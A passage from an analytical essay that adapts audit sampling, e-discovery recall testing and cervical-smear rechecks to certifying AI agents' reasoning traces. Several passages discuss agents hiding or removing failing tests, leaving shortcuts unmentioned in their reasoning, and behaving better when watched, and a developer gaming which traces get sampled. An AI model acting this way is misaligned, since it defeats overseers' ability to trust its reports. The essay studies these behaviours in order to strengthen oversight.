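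The table shows how the upper limit changes with the number of deviations. The figures for 125 items and above come from an AICPA table in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*.

| Items examined | Upper limit with no deviations | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 10.3% |
| 125 | 2.4% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

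Examining another 34 payments after finding one deviation in the first 59 raises the auditor's risk above 5%, even though a planned sample of 93 can contain one deviation and still meet that limit. The extension gives a bad control a second chance to pass. If the true deviation rate is 5%, the control passes the first stage nearly 5% of the time and the extended test another 2.6%, for a total of about 7.5%. A certifier who wants the option of reading more traces after finding a flaw should build it into her plan and start with a larger sample.

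The inspector general's office of the US housing department (HUD OIG, 2011) has a stricter rule for this kind of test, under which a single exception indicates noncompliance and the auditor then judges how serious it is. AS 2315 leaves more to the auditor's judgment, but under it auditors should also consider the cause of an exception. A forged approval calls for a wider investigation than a forgotten one. A single trace in which an agent plans to hide a failed test would also call for a wider investigation, even if the sample met the tolerable rate.

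AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (2017) explains that a representative sample should give the same result as examining every item in the same way. Even a representative sample therefore leaves nonsampling risk, such as the risk that the auditor misses an error in an item they examined. AS 2315 says good planning and supervision can make that risk negligible, which is optimistic even for audits.

### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

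When auditors test amounts, they usually care more about large items than small ones. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor selects individual dollars and checks the invoice each one belongs to, so a $12,000 invoice is twelve times as likely to be checked as a $1,000 one.

An auditor might want to select five dollars from a ledger of ten customer invoices that total $100,000. He writes down a running total of the invoices and divides $100,000 by five to get an interval of $20,000. He picks a random starting point within the first interval, say the 7,000th dollar, and selects that dollar and every 20,000th dollar after it.

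| Invoice | Amount | Running total | Selected dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,000 | $3,000 | |
| B | $12,000 | $15,000 | 7,000th |
| C | $1,000 | $16,000 | |
| D | $6,000 | $22,000 | |
| E | $30,000 | $52,000 | 27,000th and 47,000th |
| F | $4,000 | $56,000 | |
| G | $16,000 | $72,000 | 67,000th |
| H | $2,000 | $74,000 | |
| I | $8,000 | $82,000 | |
| J | $18,000 | $100,000 | 87,000th |

The auditor checks four invoices, which account for 76% of the money. Invoice E is larger than the interval, so he would have selected it whatever starting point he used.

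Suppose he finds that invoice G should have been $12,000, so its recorded amount is overstated by a quarter of that recorded amount. The selected dollar in G represents a whole $20,000 interval, so he projects an overstatement of a quarter of $20,000, or $5,000. If invoice E is too high by $600, he adds only $600, because E was certain to be selected and represents only itself. The total projected overstatement is $5,600.

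Five selections are far too few for a real audit. Even if he found no errors, the upper 95% limit would be about three intervals, or $60,000. To lower it to $5,000, he needs an interval of about $1,667 and therefore 60 selections, almost the same as the 59 payments in the attribute sample. He would end up checking at least nine of the ten invoices in this ledger, but no more than 60 in a ledger with thousands.

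The method is good at finding overstatements but poor at finding understatements. If the company recorded a $10,000 sale as $100, the auditor is unlikely to select that invoice, and the auditor cannot select a sale the company never recorded.

### What could replace money

A certifier who wanted to sample traces by importance would need a substitute for dollar amounts. Consequences are a better basis than length. Length is easy to measure, and a long trace has more room for mistakes, but a very short one may end with an agent deleting a database. Using logs of what the agent did, she could give each trace 1 point if the agent only read information, 10 if it made a reversible change, and 100 if it made a permanent one.

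Suppose that of 100,000 traces, 90,000 involve only reading, 9,000 a reversible change and 1,000 a permanent one. At 1, 10 and 100 points each, they total 280,000 points. If the certifier selects 299 points at random, about 107 will fall on permanent changes, compared with about three in a simple random sample of 299 traces. If a perfect reviewer finds no flaws, the certifier can conclude that flawed traces account for less than about 1% of the points, or 2,800. That could be 28 permanent changes or 2,800 read-only traces.

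Points are a much less reliable measure than dollars. Nobody knows whether ten reversible changes matter as much as one permanent change, and an agent's mistake can do far more harm than its score indicates, whereas an invoice can be overstated by at most its recorded amount. The developer also shouldn't set the scores, because it could make a session very unlikely to be sampled by labelling it harmless. Sampling may be unsuitable for the most serious actions. Under AS 2315, auditors should examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk, such as one whose potential misstatement alone could exceed the tolerable misstatement. A certifier could similarly read every trace behind a deletion of backups.

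### Evidence besides the sample

Auditors can work with small samples because they have other evidence. They test the company's controls, ask banks and customers to confirm balances directly, and look for odd patterns across the whole ledger. AS 2315 gives a rough formula for how such evidence reduces the burden on the sample:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

Here AR is the risk the auditor accepts of missing a material misstatement, and IR is the risk that one arises. CR is the risk that the company's controls fail to stop it, AP is the risk that analysis and other tests miss it, and TD is the risk that the detailed sample misses it. Suppose the auditor accepts an overall risk of 5%, sets IR at 100%, expects controls to fail half the time and expects analysis to miss 30% of the misstatements that remain. TD is then 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. If the tolerable misstatement is 5% of the balance,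 the auditor needs a sample of about 22 selections with no misstatements. Without evidence from controls or analysis, the auditor would need 59.

The smaller sample is justified only if the other evidence is sound. At one Grant Thornton client, staff reviewed sales with shipments above a set value. Grant Thornton tested that control but did not test any over smaller shipments. The PCAOB (2026) concluded that some of the firm's samples of revenue and receivables were too small because the firm had relied on controls without good grounds.

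Control tests carry over well to AI. A certifier can check whether a developer keeps reasoning hidden from graders, whether agents need approval for dangerous commands and whether anyone follows up on alerts. For example, she can draw an attribute sample of 59 commands that needed approval and check whether each one got it.

Outside confirmation carries over only partly to AI reasoning. If an agent says it has sent a payment or changed a file, a reviewer can confirm the action with the bank or from a server log that the agent couldn't alter, but the log won't show why the agent acted.

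Software can also analyse every trace, just as auditors increasingly use it to analyse whole ledgers. The Federal Register (2024) contains PCAOB amendments on using such tools on electronic records. But an AI monitor and a human expert read the same text, so the certifier can't multiply their miss rates, as the audit formula does. If the monitor misses 40% of shortcuts and the expert misses 60%, multiplying gives 24% missed by both. At the end of Google's training run, however, 36.4% of shortcuts went unmentioned in the reasoning, and both readers would miss at least that share in similar traces. Testing the agent's actual work would add more assurance than having a second reader check its trace.

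### What inspectors find when they recheck audits

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year. Its most serious findings, called Part I.A deficiencies, concern audits in which the firm did not have enough appropriate evidence for its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates of these deficiencies for the six largest firms.

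| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Deficient audits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 6 of 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 8 of 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 10 of 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 9 of 27 |

Auditors of brokerage firms do worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

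These percentages don't estimate how often a firm's audits are deficient overall, because inspectors choose most files that look risky and read only parts of each one. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) lists 48 risk-based selections, 12 random ones and four by a team that studies emerging topics. All eight deficient audits were among the risk-based selections. The PCAOB (2026) also reports no deficient audits among Deloitte's 12 random selections, but even if inspectors never missed a deficiency, that result would be compatible with a rate as high as 22%.

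Audit firms have less control over inspections than an AI developer has over its archive. Under the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, a firm cannot limit or influence which audits the inspectors select.

A deficient audit may still have reached the right conclusion. The six firms had 39 deficient audits between them, but the industry's Center for Audit Quality (2026) reports that restatements, in which companies correct their published accounts, have stayed in single digits in recent years, and that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led to one. The company in that case, a health care client of BDO, had miscalculated losses on businesses it planned to sell (PCAOB, 2026). The low number of restatements is only partly reassuring, because inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but not its underlying books. At one of PwC's clients, the PCAOB (2026)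 faulted the audit of some convertible debt, and the company restated its accounts for reasons unrelated to the inspection.

Few of the findings concern sampling. Across the six reports, the sampling standard, AS 2315, accounts for six of the 127 citations of auditing standards in Part I.A for 2025. Far more often, firms failed to test a control properly or accepted data and assumptions without checking them. A certifier should expect a similar pattern, and spend at least as much effort on how experts examine each trace as on how many traces they read.

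The Big Four's combined deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private before publication. The post puts the odds that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000, but calls its own explanation speculative.

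A fall in published deficiency rates may mean that audits have fewer flaws or that inspectors are missing more of them. Inspectors could measure whether their sensitivity had changed by also reviewing a few files with planted errors each year. That test wouldn't detect whether the board had removed valid findings afterwards, so someone would also have to compare the draft reports with the published ones.

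### Checking reasoning without an invoice

An auditor who doubts a ledger entry can ask for the supplier's invoice or write to the bank. Some parts of a trace can be checked in a similar way. If an agent writes that all the tests passed, a reviewer can check the log. If it writes out a derivation, an expert can redo the work, preferably before seeing an answer that could sway her. But if it writes that it removed a test because the test was out of date, the reviewer has no outside record to check that reason against.

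Auditors face this difficulty when accounts depend on what managers intend to do. A US company can leave certain taxes on foreign earnings out of its accounts if it plans to keep the money invested abroad indefinitely. The PCAOB (2026) found a deficiency in one Ernst & Young audit because the firm had done nothing beyond asking management to check the evidence for such plans. Reading a trace to learn why a model acted is much like asking management. The answer may be true, but the certifier needs other evidence to support it.

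Unlike an auditor, she can run the agent again under different conditions. She could give it the same task with a test that is clearly up to date and that its code fails. If it removes that test too, its stated reason probably did not fully explain the first removal. She would need many runs to allow for chance, and the agent might behave better if it recognised that it was being checked. Without such evidence, she can certify that the written reasoning supports the action, but not that the agent acted for that reason.

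## Blind sampling of machine-sorted documents in lawsuits

In large American lawsuits, lawyers check samples of judgments that software has made. This is closer to certifying AI reasoning than an auditor's work is. Each side must hand over the documents the other side requests, and a company may have to search millions of emails and files to find them. Under technology-assisted review, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, software learns from those decisions and ranks the rest, and lawyers read the ones near the top. Nobody reads the remainder, so the lawyers need to show that they left few relevant documents behind. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that a federal judge first approved the method in 2012.

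### Recall and elusion

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Lawyers can estimate elusion by reading a random sample of the discards, then use it to work out recall.

Suppose software sorts a million documents. It passes 100,000 to the lawyers, 50,000 of them relevant, and discards the other 900,000. An expert reads 2,000 of the discards at random and finds 10 relevant ones. Estimated elusion, the share of discards that are relevant, is therefore 0.5%. This implies 4,500 missed documents, so estimated recall is 50,000 / (50,000 + 4,500), or about 92%. The 95% interval for elusion is 0.24% to 0.92%, which corresponds to between about 2,200 and 8,300 missed documents and a recall between 86% and 96%.

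Recall can be much worse at the same elusion rate. If only 5,000 of the documents that the software selected were relevant, missing 4,500 others would put recall at 53%, with an interval from 38% to 70%. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, criticise lawyers for describing a sample of 2,400 documents as having a "±2%" margin of error, because the margin on recall is several times larger. They think that such a sample may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that small samples can mislead because they may contain no relevant discards, which makes recall look perfect. With elusion at 0.5%, a sample of 200 discards would contain no relevant documents 37% of the time.

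Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that reading more of the documents the software selected can't put any useful limit on what it missed. Their argument is that a reviewer who reads only the selected documents would see exactly the same thing if every discarded document were relevant, so she can't rule that out.

A certifier could use the same method to test an AI monitor that sorts reasoning traces. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 traces, all of them flawed, and clears the other 99,000. If a perfect reviewer reads a random sample of 2,000 cleared traces and finds no flaws, the certifier can be 95% confident that the monitor missed at most about 148 flawed traces, so its recall is at least 87%. If the monitor had flagged only 100 flawed traces, the same clean sample would show only that its recall is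 at least 40%.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

*In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), an order from the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois, contains a detailed test of this kind. Buyers had accused chicken producers of fixing prices. Maura Grossman, who co-wrote the criticism above, signed the order as special master, an expert whom the court appoints to help manage a case.

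Once a party believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents, it draws 3,000 at random from the groups below.

| Group | Sample if software sorted the documents | Sample if people did all the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that the review marked relevant | 500 | 500 |
| Documents that a person rejected | 500 | 2,500 |
| Documents that software excluded from human review | 2,000 | none |

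The party mixes the 3,000 documents and hides which group each came from and how anyone had marked it. A lawyer who knows the case then judges every document afresh. The party may choose a lawyer who worked on the original review, so the reviewer need not be independent.

Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know the earlier verdict to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from questioners who knew the answer. A lawyer who knows that software rejected a document may be inclined to reject it too, a form of anchoring. Mixing discards with other documents may also help her stay alert, because if she read only discards in the example above, she would see one relevant document in 200.

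To continue the example, suppose the lawyers marked 50,000 of the 100,000 documents relevant and rejected the other 50,000, making some mistakes each way. The blind reviewer finds that 450 of the 500 sampled from the first group are relevant, as are 50 of the 500 that the lawyers rejected and 10 of the 2,000 that the software excluded. The order's formula scales each result up to the size of its group:

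- found: 50,000 × 450/500 = 45,000
- read but wrongly rejected: 50,000 × 50/500 = 5,000
- never read: 900,000 × 10/2,000 = 4,500

Estimated recall is 45,000 / 54,500, or 83%, with an interval of roughly 77% to 87%. The software passed 92% of the relevant documents to the lawyers, who then rejected some of them. Sampling only the documents the software discarded would not have revealed that loss. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, also recommends sampling all three groups.

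Even 83% may be too high, because the order assumes that the collection was complete before the review began. Parties often use keywords to shrink the collection first. If the keywords kept 70% of the relevant documents, recall for the whole search would be 58%. For the same reason, a certifier should draw her sample before anyone filters the traces.

The order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but it doesn't make that range a pass mark. The parties must also consider what the missed documents contain, because one email in which executives agree on a price could matter more than a hundred duplicates.

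### When experts disagree about relevance

*Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) cites a study in which seven teams reviewed the same documents. Pairs of teams agreed on between 66% and 85% of them. When few documents are relevant, even these figures can overstate reviewers' consistency, because two people who each marked a random tenth of a collection as relevant would agree on 82% of it.

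In their 2021 article, Grossman and Cormack estimate that if two experts each reviewed an entire collection, the first would find about 65% of the documents the second considered relevant, a measure called recall. The second would consider about 65% of the first expert's choices relevant. A majority vote of three experts might raise both figures to 75%. The 70% to 80% recall range in the Broiler Chicken order is therefore close to the limit of what can be measured, given how often experts disagree.

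Most of this disagreement may come from mistakes rather than differences of opinion. In their 2012 article, Grossman and Cormack examined an exercise in which law students and contract lawyers marked about 49,000 documents. Research teams could appeal any decision to a senior lawyer. They appealed about 5% and won 89% of those appeals. Grossman and Cormack reread a sample of the overturned decisions and judged that nearly 90% had been clear mistakes by the first reviewer. They judged the senior lawyer clearly wrong in about 5% and considered the remaining 5% or so arguable.

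Both had taken part in the exercise, Grossman as one of the senior lawyers, so they were not neutral judges. When she reconsidered ten of her most debatable rulings without seeing her earlier answers, she confirmed only five.

The effect of a reviewer's errors on the recall estimate depends on where she makes them. If the blind reviewer overlooks 35% of the relevant documents in every group, the estimate stays the same, because the number the software found and the total shrink in proportion. This is an advantage of having one person judge all the groups. But the documents that software misses may also be harder for people to recognise. If she overlooks 35% of relevant documents only among the discards, the 10 she found there represent about 15, and correcting for this lowers the recall estimate from 92% to 88%.

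The reviewer's false alarms don't cancel out, because nearly all the discarded documents are irrelevant. If she wrongly marks just 0.25% of the irrelevant documents as relevant, five of her ten finds are false and the software's recall is actually about 96%. A second expert can quickly recheck the ten finds, but looking for misses means rereading the other 1,990 documents. Misses can cancel out in recall, which is a ratio, but not in a flaw rate, so a certifier who reports a flaw rate always has to correct for them.

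### What the opposing party sees and can contest

Under the Broiler Chicken order, the opposing party receives a table of all 3,000 documents, showing each one's group and the blind reviewer's verdict. It also receives the recall calculation and a copy of every relevant document in the sample that it did not already have, except privileged ones. It can then argue that the review is incomplete. If the two sides can't agree, the special master decides, and either side can ask the court to review her decision. If too many important documents remain, the party producing the documents continues the review and repeats the test as needed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain that a repeat needs a fresh sample because documents used to improve a search can't also be used to certify it.

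An opponent has a reason to look for mistakes that the company's own lawyer may prefer not to find. The high success rate of appeals in the 2009 exercise suggests that motivated challengers can find real errors. An opponent may also have outside evidence, such as a reply to a missing email, found in another company's files.

Yet the order limits how far the opponent can check the blind reviewer. The opponent gets copies of the discarded documents that she judged relevant, but not of those she judged irrelevant. It can dispute how serious the known misses are, but it can't easily find any she overlooked. In a 2025 case over assaults on Uber passengers, a court allowed a closer check. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* reports that Uber could review samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity, learn which items their lawyers had marked relevant and negotiate over disputed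 ones. Someone challenging an AI certificate would similarly need to see traces that the expert had passed as sound.

The opponent may also want proof that the sample was random. On her podcast *Meet and Confer*, Kelly Twigger discusses a protocol for sampling AI prompts that uses a hash, a fixed calculation that turns each prompt's identification number into a random-looking code. The party holding the prompts discloses every eligible number and its code, so the other side can repeat the draw and count the eligible prompts. An AI developer could do the same for traces without revealing their contents. The certifier would still have to check that the list was complete. She should also add her own random number to the calculation after the developer has finalized the list, so that nobody can choose identification numbers to influence which traces are drawn.

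### Language models as document reviewers

Language models can now classify documents as relevant or not on their own, following written instructions. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn used a tool called Relativity aiR to make the final decisions, while people checked samples. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human checkers, but a federal judge in northern California refused the request in June 2026. Toal and colleagues report that the plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the collection, 204,444 documents, while the judge wanted evidence of a specific deficiency. That requirement is hard for an opponent to meet, because the elusion estimate may be the best evidence of a deficiency.

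Two days later, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of training documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes courts as split on how much a party must disclose about its review.

The parties in *James v. Cerebras*, also in northern California, agreed on much fuller disclosure in July 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists the terms. Each side must disclose its models and prompts, and report changes to a prompt within three business days. It must also sample the documents the AI rejects, and the parties expect elusion of no more than 3%. At that limit, 900,000 rejected documents could still include 27,000 relevant ones. If the search had found 50,000 relevant documents, its recall would then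 be only 65%.

ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) concludes from the contrast with *Schulte* that a party should secure access to such figures at the start of a case. A certifier should likewise secure access before agreeing to review a developer's traces, because she may have even less power to demand it later.

### Judging a document and judging a trace

An expert can check the software's decision about an email by reading the email. If executives discuss prices in it, it is relevant to a price-fixing case, however the software reached its decision. According to Berman and colleagues, Relativity aiR also writes an explanation of each decision and an argument against it. The expert doesn't have to trust either, because she can read the document itself.

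An AI agent's reasoning trace may not show whether the agent cheated. If a model leaves 36.4% of its shortcuts unmentioned, as in Google's accidental training run, a monitor that flags every mentioned shortcut has a recall of 64%. Experts who read every cleared trace blind would find nothing wrong and report a recall of 100%, and an opponent who read the same traces could not correct them.

The method carries over best to flaws that are visible in the text, such as an invalid step in a derivation.

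## The 10% recheck of negative cervical smears

A reviewer can look at a visible flaw and still approve the work. Laboratories that examine cervical smears have decades of data on how often trained people do this. For a smear, or Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory screener called a cytotechnologist searches them under a microscope for abnormalities that could lead to cancer. In routine screening, about 3% of slides are abnormal. A pathologist examines every slide the screener flags, but nobody rechecks most of the slides the screener calls negative.

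*Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, separates two ways a smear can be wrongly negative. Either the clinician collected no abnormal cells, or the cells are on the slide and the screener misses them. Rechecks are meant to catch the second kind of error. They can't help with the first, which is like a reasoning trace that never mentions the model's shortcut.

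### The 1988 law and its rules

In late 1987, The Wall Street Journal reported that American laboratories were missing cancers, and blamed overworked and poorly educated screeners and a lack of quality control. Both houses of Congress held hearings the following spring and then passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. CMS, which administers the law, recounts this history in its 2009 proposal, *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program*.

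Under the federal rule 42 CFR 493.1274, a laboratory must recheck at least 10% of the cases that its screeners call negative, and must finish each recheck before it reports the patient's result. A supervisor or an experienced screener does the recheck. The laboratory selects cases at random, but must include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. Under the Illinois *Administrative Code*, high-risk slides can make up as much as half of the 10%.

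CDC explains that a laboratory can calculate its miss rate, or compare itself with other laboratories, only from random rechecks. Targeted rechecks, including those of high-risk patients' slides, help it find particular problems, such as a struggling screener. Combining the two distorts the miss rate. Suppose that 1% of ordinary negatives and 4% of high-risk negatives are really abnormal, and that high-risk patients account for 5% of all negatives. If the recheckers missed nothing, a recheck split evenly between the groups would find errors in 2.5% of slides, but the true rate among all negatives is 1.15%.

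The law also limits workloads, to prevent mistakes caused by fatigue or haste. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, or spend less than eight hours on that many, which allows just under five minutes a slide. The regulation calls this an absolute maximum rather than a target. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener, based partly on the recheck results, and reassesses it at least every six months. The Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026) would cap cervical slides in New York at 80 a day. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports higher limits where a computer helps to find suspicious cells, at 200 slides a day for one device and 170 for another.

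An expert who spends 12.3 minutes on each trace would read 39 in eight hours. Her daily limit should depend on how well she detects flaws at that pace, as a screener's does.

### What the recheckers missed

Most American laboratories that measured their screeners by rechecking reported sensitivities well above 95%, but large blinded studies consistently found around 80%. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, attribute the gap mainly to the recheckers. The recheckers caught only about 30% of the missed slides at the lowest threshold, which counts cells that are merely atypical, and none at higher thresholds. A laboratory couldn't see this in its own data because the slides it rechecked included none already known to be abnormal.

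The 30% comes from a trial of AutoPap, a computerised slide reader, which Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur analysed in *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (2001). The two-arm trial of 25,124 slides compared ordinary screening and rechecking with screening and rechecking by AutoPap. At the lowest threshold, human recheckers missed 73% of the abnormal slides, more than three times the miss rate of the first readers. AutoPap rechecking missed 34%.

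The human recheckers found only 11 abnormal slides. If those were 27% of the total, there were about 41 to find, and the 95% interval for the recheckers' sensitivity is roughly 16% to 42%. The finding that they caught nothing at the next threshold, low-grade lesions, is based on even fewer cases. The trial is good evidence that rechecking was poor, but the 30% figure is too imprecise to use as a constant elsewhere.

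Recheckers probably do worse than first readers because they get harder slides. The first reader has already caught most of the obvious abnormalities, so the abnormal slides that remain mostly have only a few abnormal cells or are obscured by blood. Recheckers also know that a colleague called the slide negative, and they see very few abnormal slides. Laboratory experiments suggest that people are more likely to miss abnormalities when they are rare.

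A 10% recheck with 30% sensitivity finds 3% of a laboratory's misses. Suppose a screener reads 16,000 slides a year, of which 480 are abnormal, and misses 96 of them. About ten of those will fall in the recheck, and the rechecker will catch about three. A screener who misses only 48 would still have three or more caught in about 18% of years. A supervisor who adjusts workload limits based on such small numbers will often reward or punish screeners for luck. Gill, a cytology consultant, warns in *Automated Cytology Workload* (2012), a submission to a federal advisory committee, that laboratories can discipline screeners unfairly because they don't know how to make this comparison.

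### Correcting the miss rate

In its guidance, CDC calculates a laboratory's miss rate by dividing the number of abnormal slides found on recheck by the total found in the first screening and the recheck. In its example, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, then rechecks the other 980 and finds five more. The miss rate is 5/25, or 20%. Some published studies have instead divided by the number of slides rechecked, which here would give 0.5%. According to CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, this is one reason published rates range from less than 1% to 93%.

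Both calculations assume that the recheckers find everything. Suppose that a laboratory has an apparent miss rate of 5%, meaning that for every 95 abnormal slides found at first reading, rechecks of the negatives find five more. If recheckers catch 30% of the misses, those five represent 5/0.3, or 16.7. The shortcut that Renshaw and colleagues use divides the apparent miss rate by the second reader's sensitivity:

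5% / 0.30 = 16.7%

The extra misses also belong in the denominator, because they are abnormal slides too. Correcting for this gives

16.7 / (95 + 16.7) = 14.9%

The laboratory's sensitivity is therefore about 85% rather than 95%. If the recheckers' sensitivity is between 16% and 42%, the true miss rate is between 11% and 25%, a range that includes the 20% from the blinded studies.

The shortcut is less accurate when misses are common. In the CDC example, it would turn 20% into 67%, while the full correction gives 45%.

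Gill lists three quite different laboratories that would all report a miss rate of about 5%. The table shows the figures for each laboratory per 100 abnormal slides, assuming it rechecks every negative or scales up from a random sample.

| First readers catch | Recheckers catch | Found at first reading | Found on recheck | Apparent miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 90 | 5 | 5.3% | 10% |
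| 80% | 25% | 80 | 5 | 5.9% | 20% |
| 70% | 12.5% | 70 | 3.75 | 5.1% | 30% |

In Gill's words, "The worse the rescreening, the better the screening appears to be." He adds that laboratories have little incentive to recheck well. One laboratory rechecked 200,000 smears over three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners. Weak rechecking is a more likely explanation than excellent screening by all 33. An AI developer that pays for a second review of its traces would have the same reason to welcome a reviewer who rarely finds errors.

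### Taking a quick look first

Rapid prescreening reverses the order, with one screener looking quickly at every slide before a colleague examines it fully. The quick look therefore includes the abnormal slides that the colleague will later find, and it can be judged by how many of them it flags.

Renshaw and colleagues studied the method at McGill University Health Center in Montreal, where the quick look took 45 to 90 seconds. The first screener recorded a verdict on a worksheet without marking the slide, and a different screener then examined the slide without knowing that verdict. A pathologist settled every case that either screener flagged.

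Suppose that 10,000 slides go through this process. The full readers find 255 abnormal slides, of which the quick readers had flagged 102. The quick readers also flagged 18 abnormal slides that the full readers missed. The full readers therefore caught 102 of the 120 abnormal slides that the quick readers flagged, so their estimated sensitivity is 85%. This implies that they missed 45 abnormal slides in all, including 27 that nobody found. The McGill shortcut gives the same answer here because it takes the quick readers' sensitivity from the same known abnormal slides. It overshoots only when someone applies it to a recheck with a sensitivity taken from elsewhere.

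The estimate assumes that the two readers' misses are statistically independent. If both tend to miss the same difficult slides, the quick look will catch a smaller share of the full readers' misses than its overall record suggests. In the example, it caught 40% of the slides the full readers found. If it catches only 20% of those they missed, its 18 extra finds represent 90 misses, and the full readers' sensitivity is 74%.

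The McGill study covered 51,792 routine smears over 16 months. The laboratory's corrected sensitivity was 85% in the first half and 88% in the second, but individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%. Some of that spread may be chance. One screener read only 281 slides, about nine of which would have been abnormal, and a person with a true sensitivity of 85% would catch all nine about 23% of the time. Even so, a certificate that quotes a team's average sensitivity could be badly wrong about the trace reviewer who read a particular batch.

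The study also tested an indicator that is easier to measure, the share of slides that each screener called abnormal. Its correlation with sensitivity was 0.83 in the first half but fell to 0.28 in the second, when the laboratory was doing slightly better. A very low share of abnormal calls may therefore help identify a poor reviewer, but it can't replace measuring the reviewer's sensitivity.

The quick look does better than the 10% recheck mostly because it covers every slide. In the example of 10,000 slides, it takes about 170 hours at a minute each and catches 18 of the full readers' 45 misses. A 10% recheck takes about 80 hours at the speed of a full reading and finds one or two misses if its sensitivity is 30%. Studies of actual laboratories point the same way. *Improvement in the routine screening of cervical smears* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2011) describes the random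 10% recheck as the least effective available method for detecting misses.

Other laboratories take the quick look after the full reading, a method called rapid review. *100% rapid rescreening for quality assurance in a quality control program* compares the two methods on 2,568 negative smears. Rapid review of all of them found 34 with abnormal cells, while a full recheck of a random tenth found none. A random tenth would include none of the 34 only about 3% of the time, so the rechecker probably examined at least one of them and called it negative.

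But rapid review has the same weakness as an ordinary recheck, because its readers see only slides that someone has already passed. *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing* pooled 14 studies and estimated a miss rate of only 2.0% for first readers, a tenth of what the blinded studies found. Rapid review found squamous lesions, the more common kind of precancerous change, in 0.07% of the slides. *Significant reduction in the rate of false negative cervical smears* used a computerised instrument and found them in 1.3% of ordinary negative smears. The groups of patients differed, but an 18-fold gap is hard to explain by that difference alone.

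Gill doubts prescreening too, saying that no rapid method improves screening measurably and sustainably. Laboratories in Canada and the United Kingdom have adopted prescreening, but American laboratories generally have not. Lei, Falcaro and colleagues (2025), in *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection*, examined how European programmes measure missed disease. They accept that rapid review could give a reasonable early warning about a screener if the laboratory certifies its reviewers properly, but point out that the review is itself subjective and is not confirmed by a tissue sample.

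A certifier could use the same design by having one expert skim every sampled trace before another reads it in full. The certifier could then estimate each reader's sensitivity from the flaws the other found. The skim would be better at catching flaws that stand out, such as a plan to disable a test, than an error buried in a long derivation.

### What random rechecks are still good for

The 2001 trial counted the misses that rechecks catch but could not count those that screeners avoid because they know a supervisor may look at any slide. This deterrent effect could be larger than the direct one, at least for carelessness, though it won't help a screener who is already doing his best.

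Rechecks are also much better at exposing a screener who doesn't read the slides at all. If the screener in the earlier example passed all 16,000 slides without looking, about 48 abnormal slides would reach the recheck instead of ten. At 30% sensitivity, the rechecker would find about 14 of them, and probably more, because many would be obvious.

The results also give screeners some feedback. A laboratory must compare each screener's record with its overall figures, document any discrepancy and take corrective action where appropriate. A patient whose slide is rechecked benefits directly, because the laboratory can correct the result before reporting it.

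Outside inspections give laboratories another reason to take care. Under arrangements CDC described in 1997, a contractor's screeners could re-examine at least 0.1% of a laboratory's yearly slides, with a minimum of 100, including both positive and negative ones. Regulators closed ten laboratories between 1992 and 1994. Inspections can lead to a bad laboratory being closed even if its managers ignore the results of an internal recheck.

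### Planting known errors

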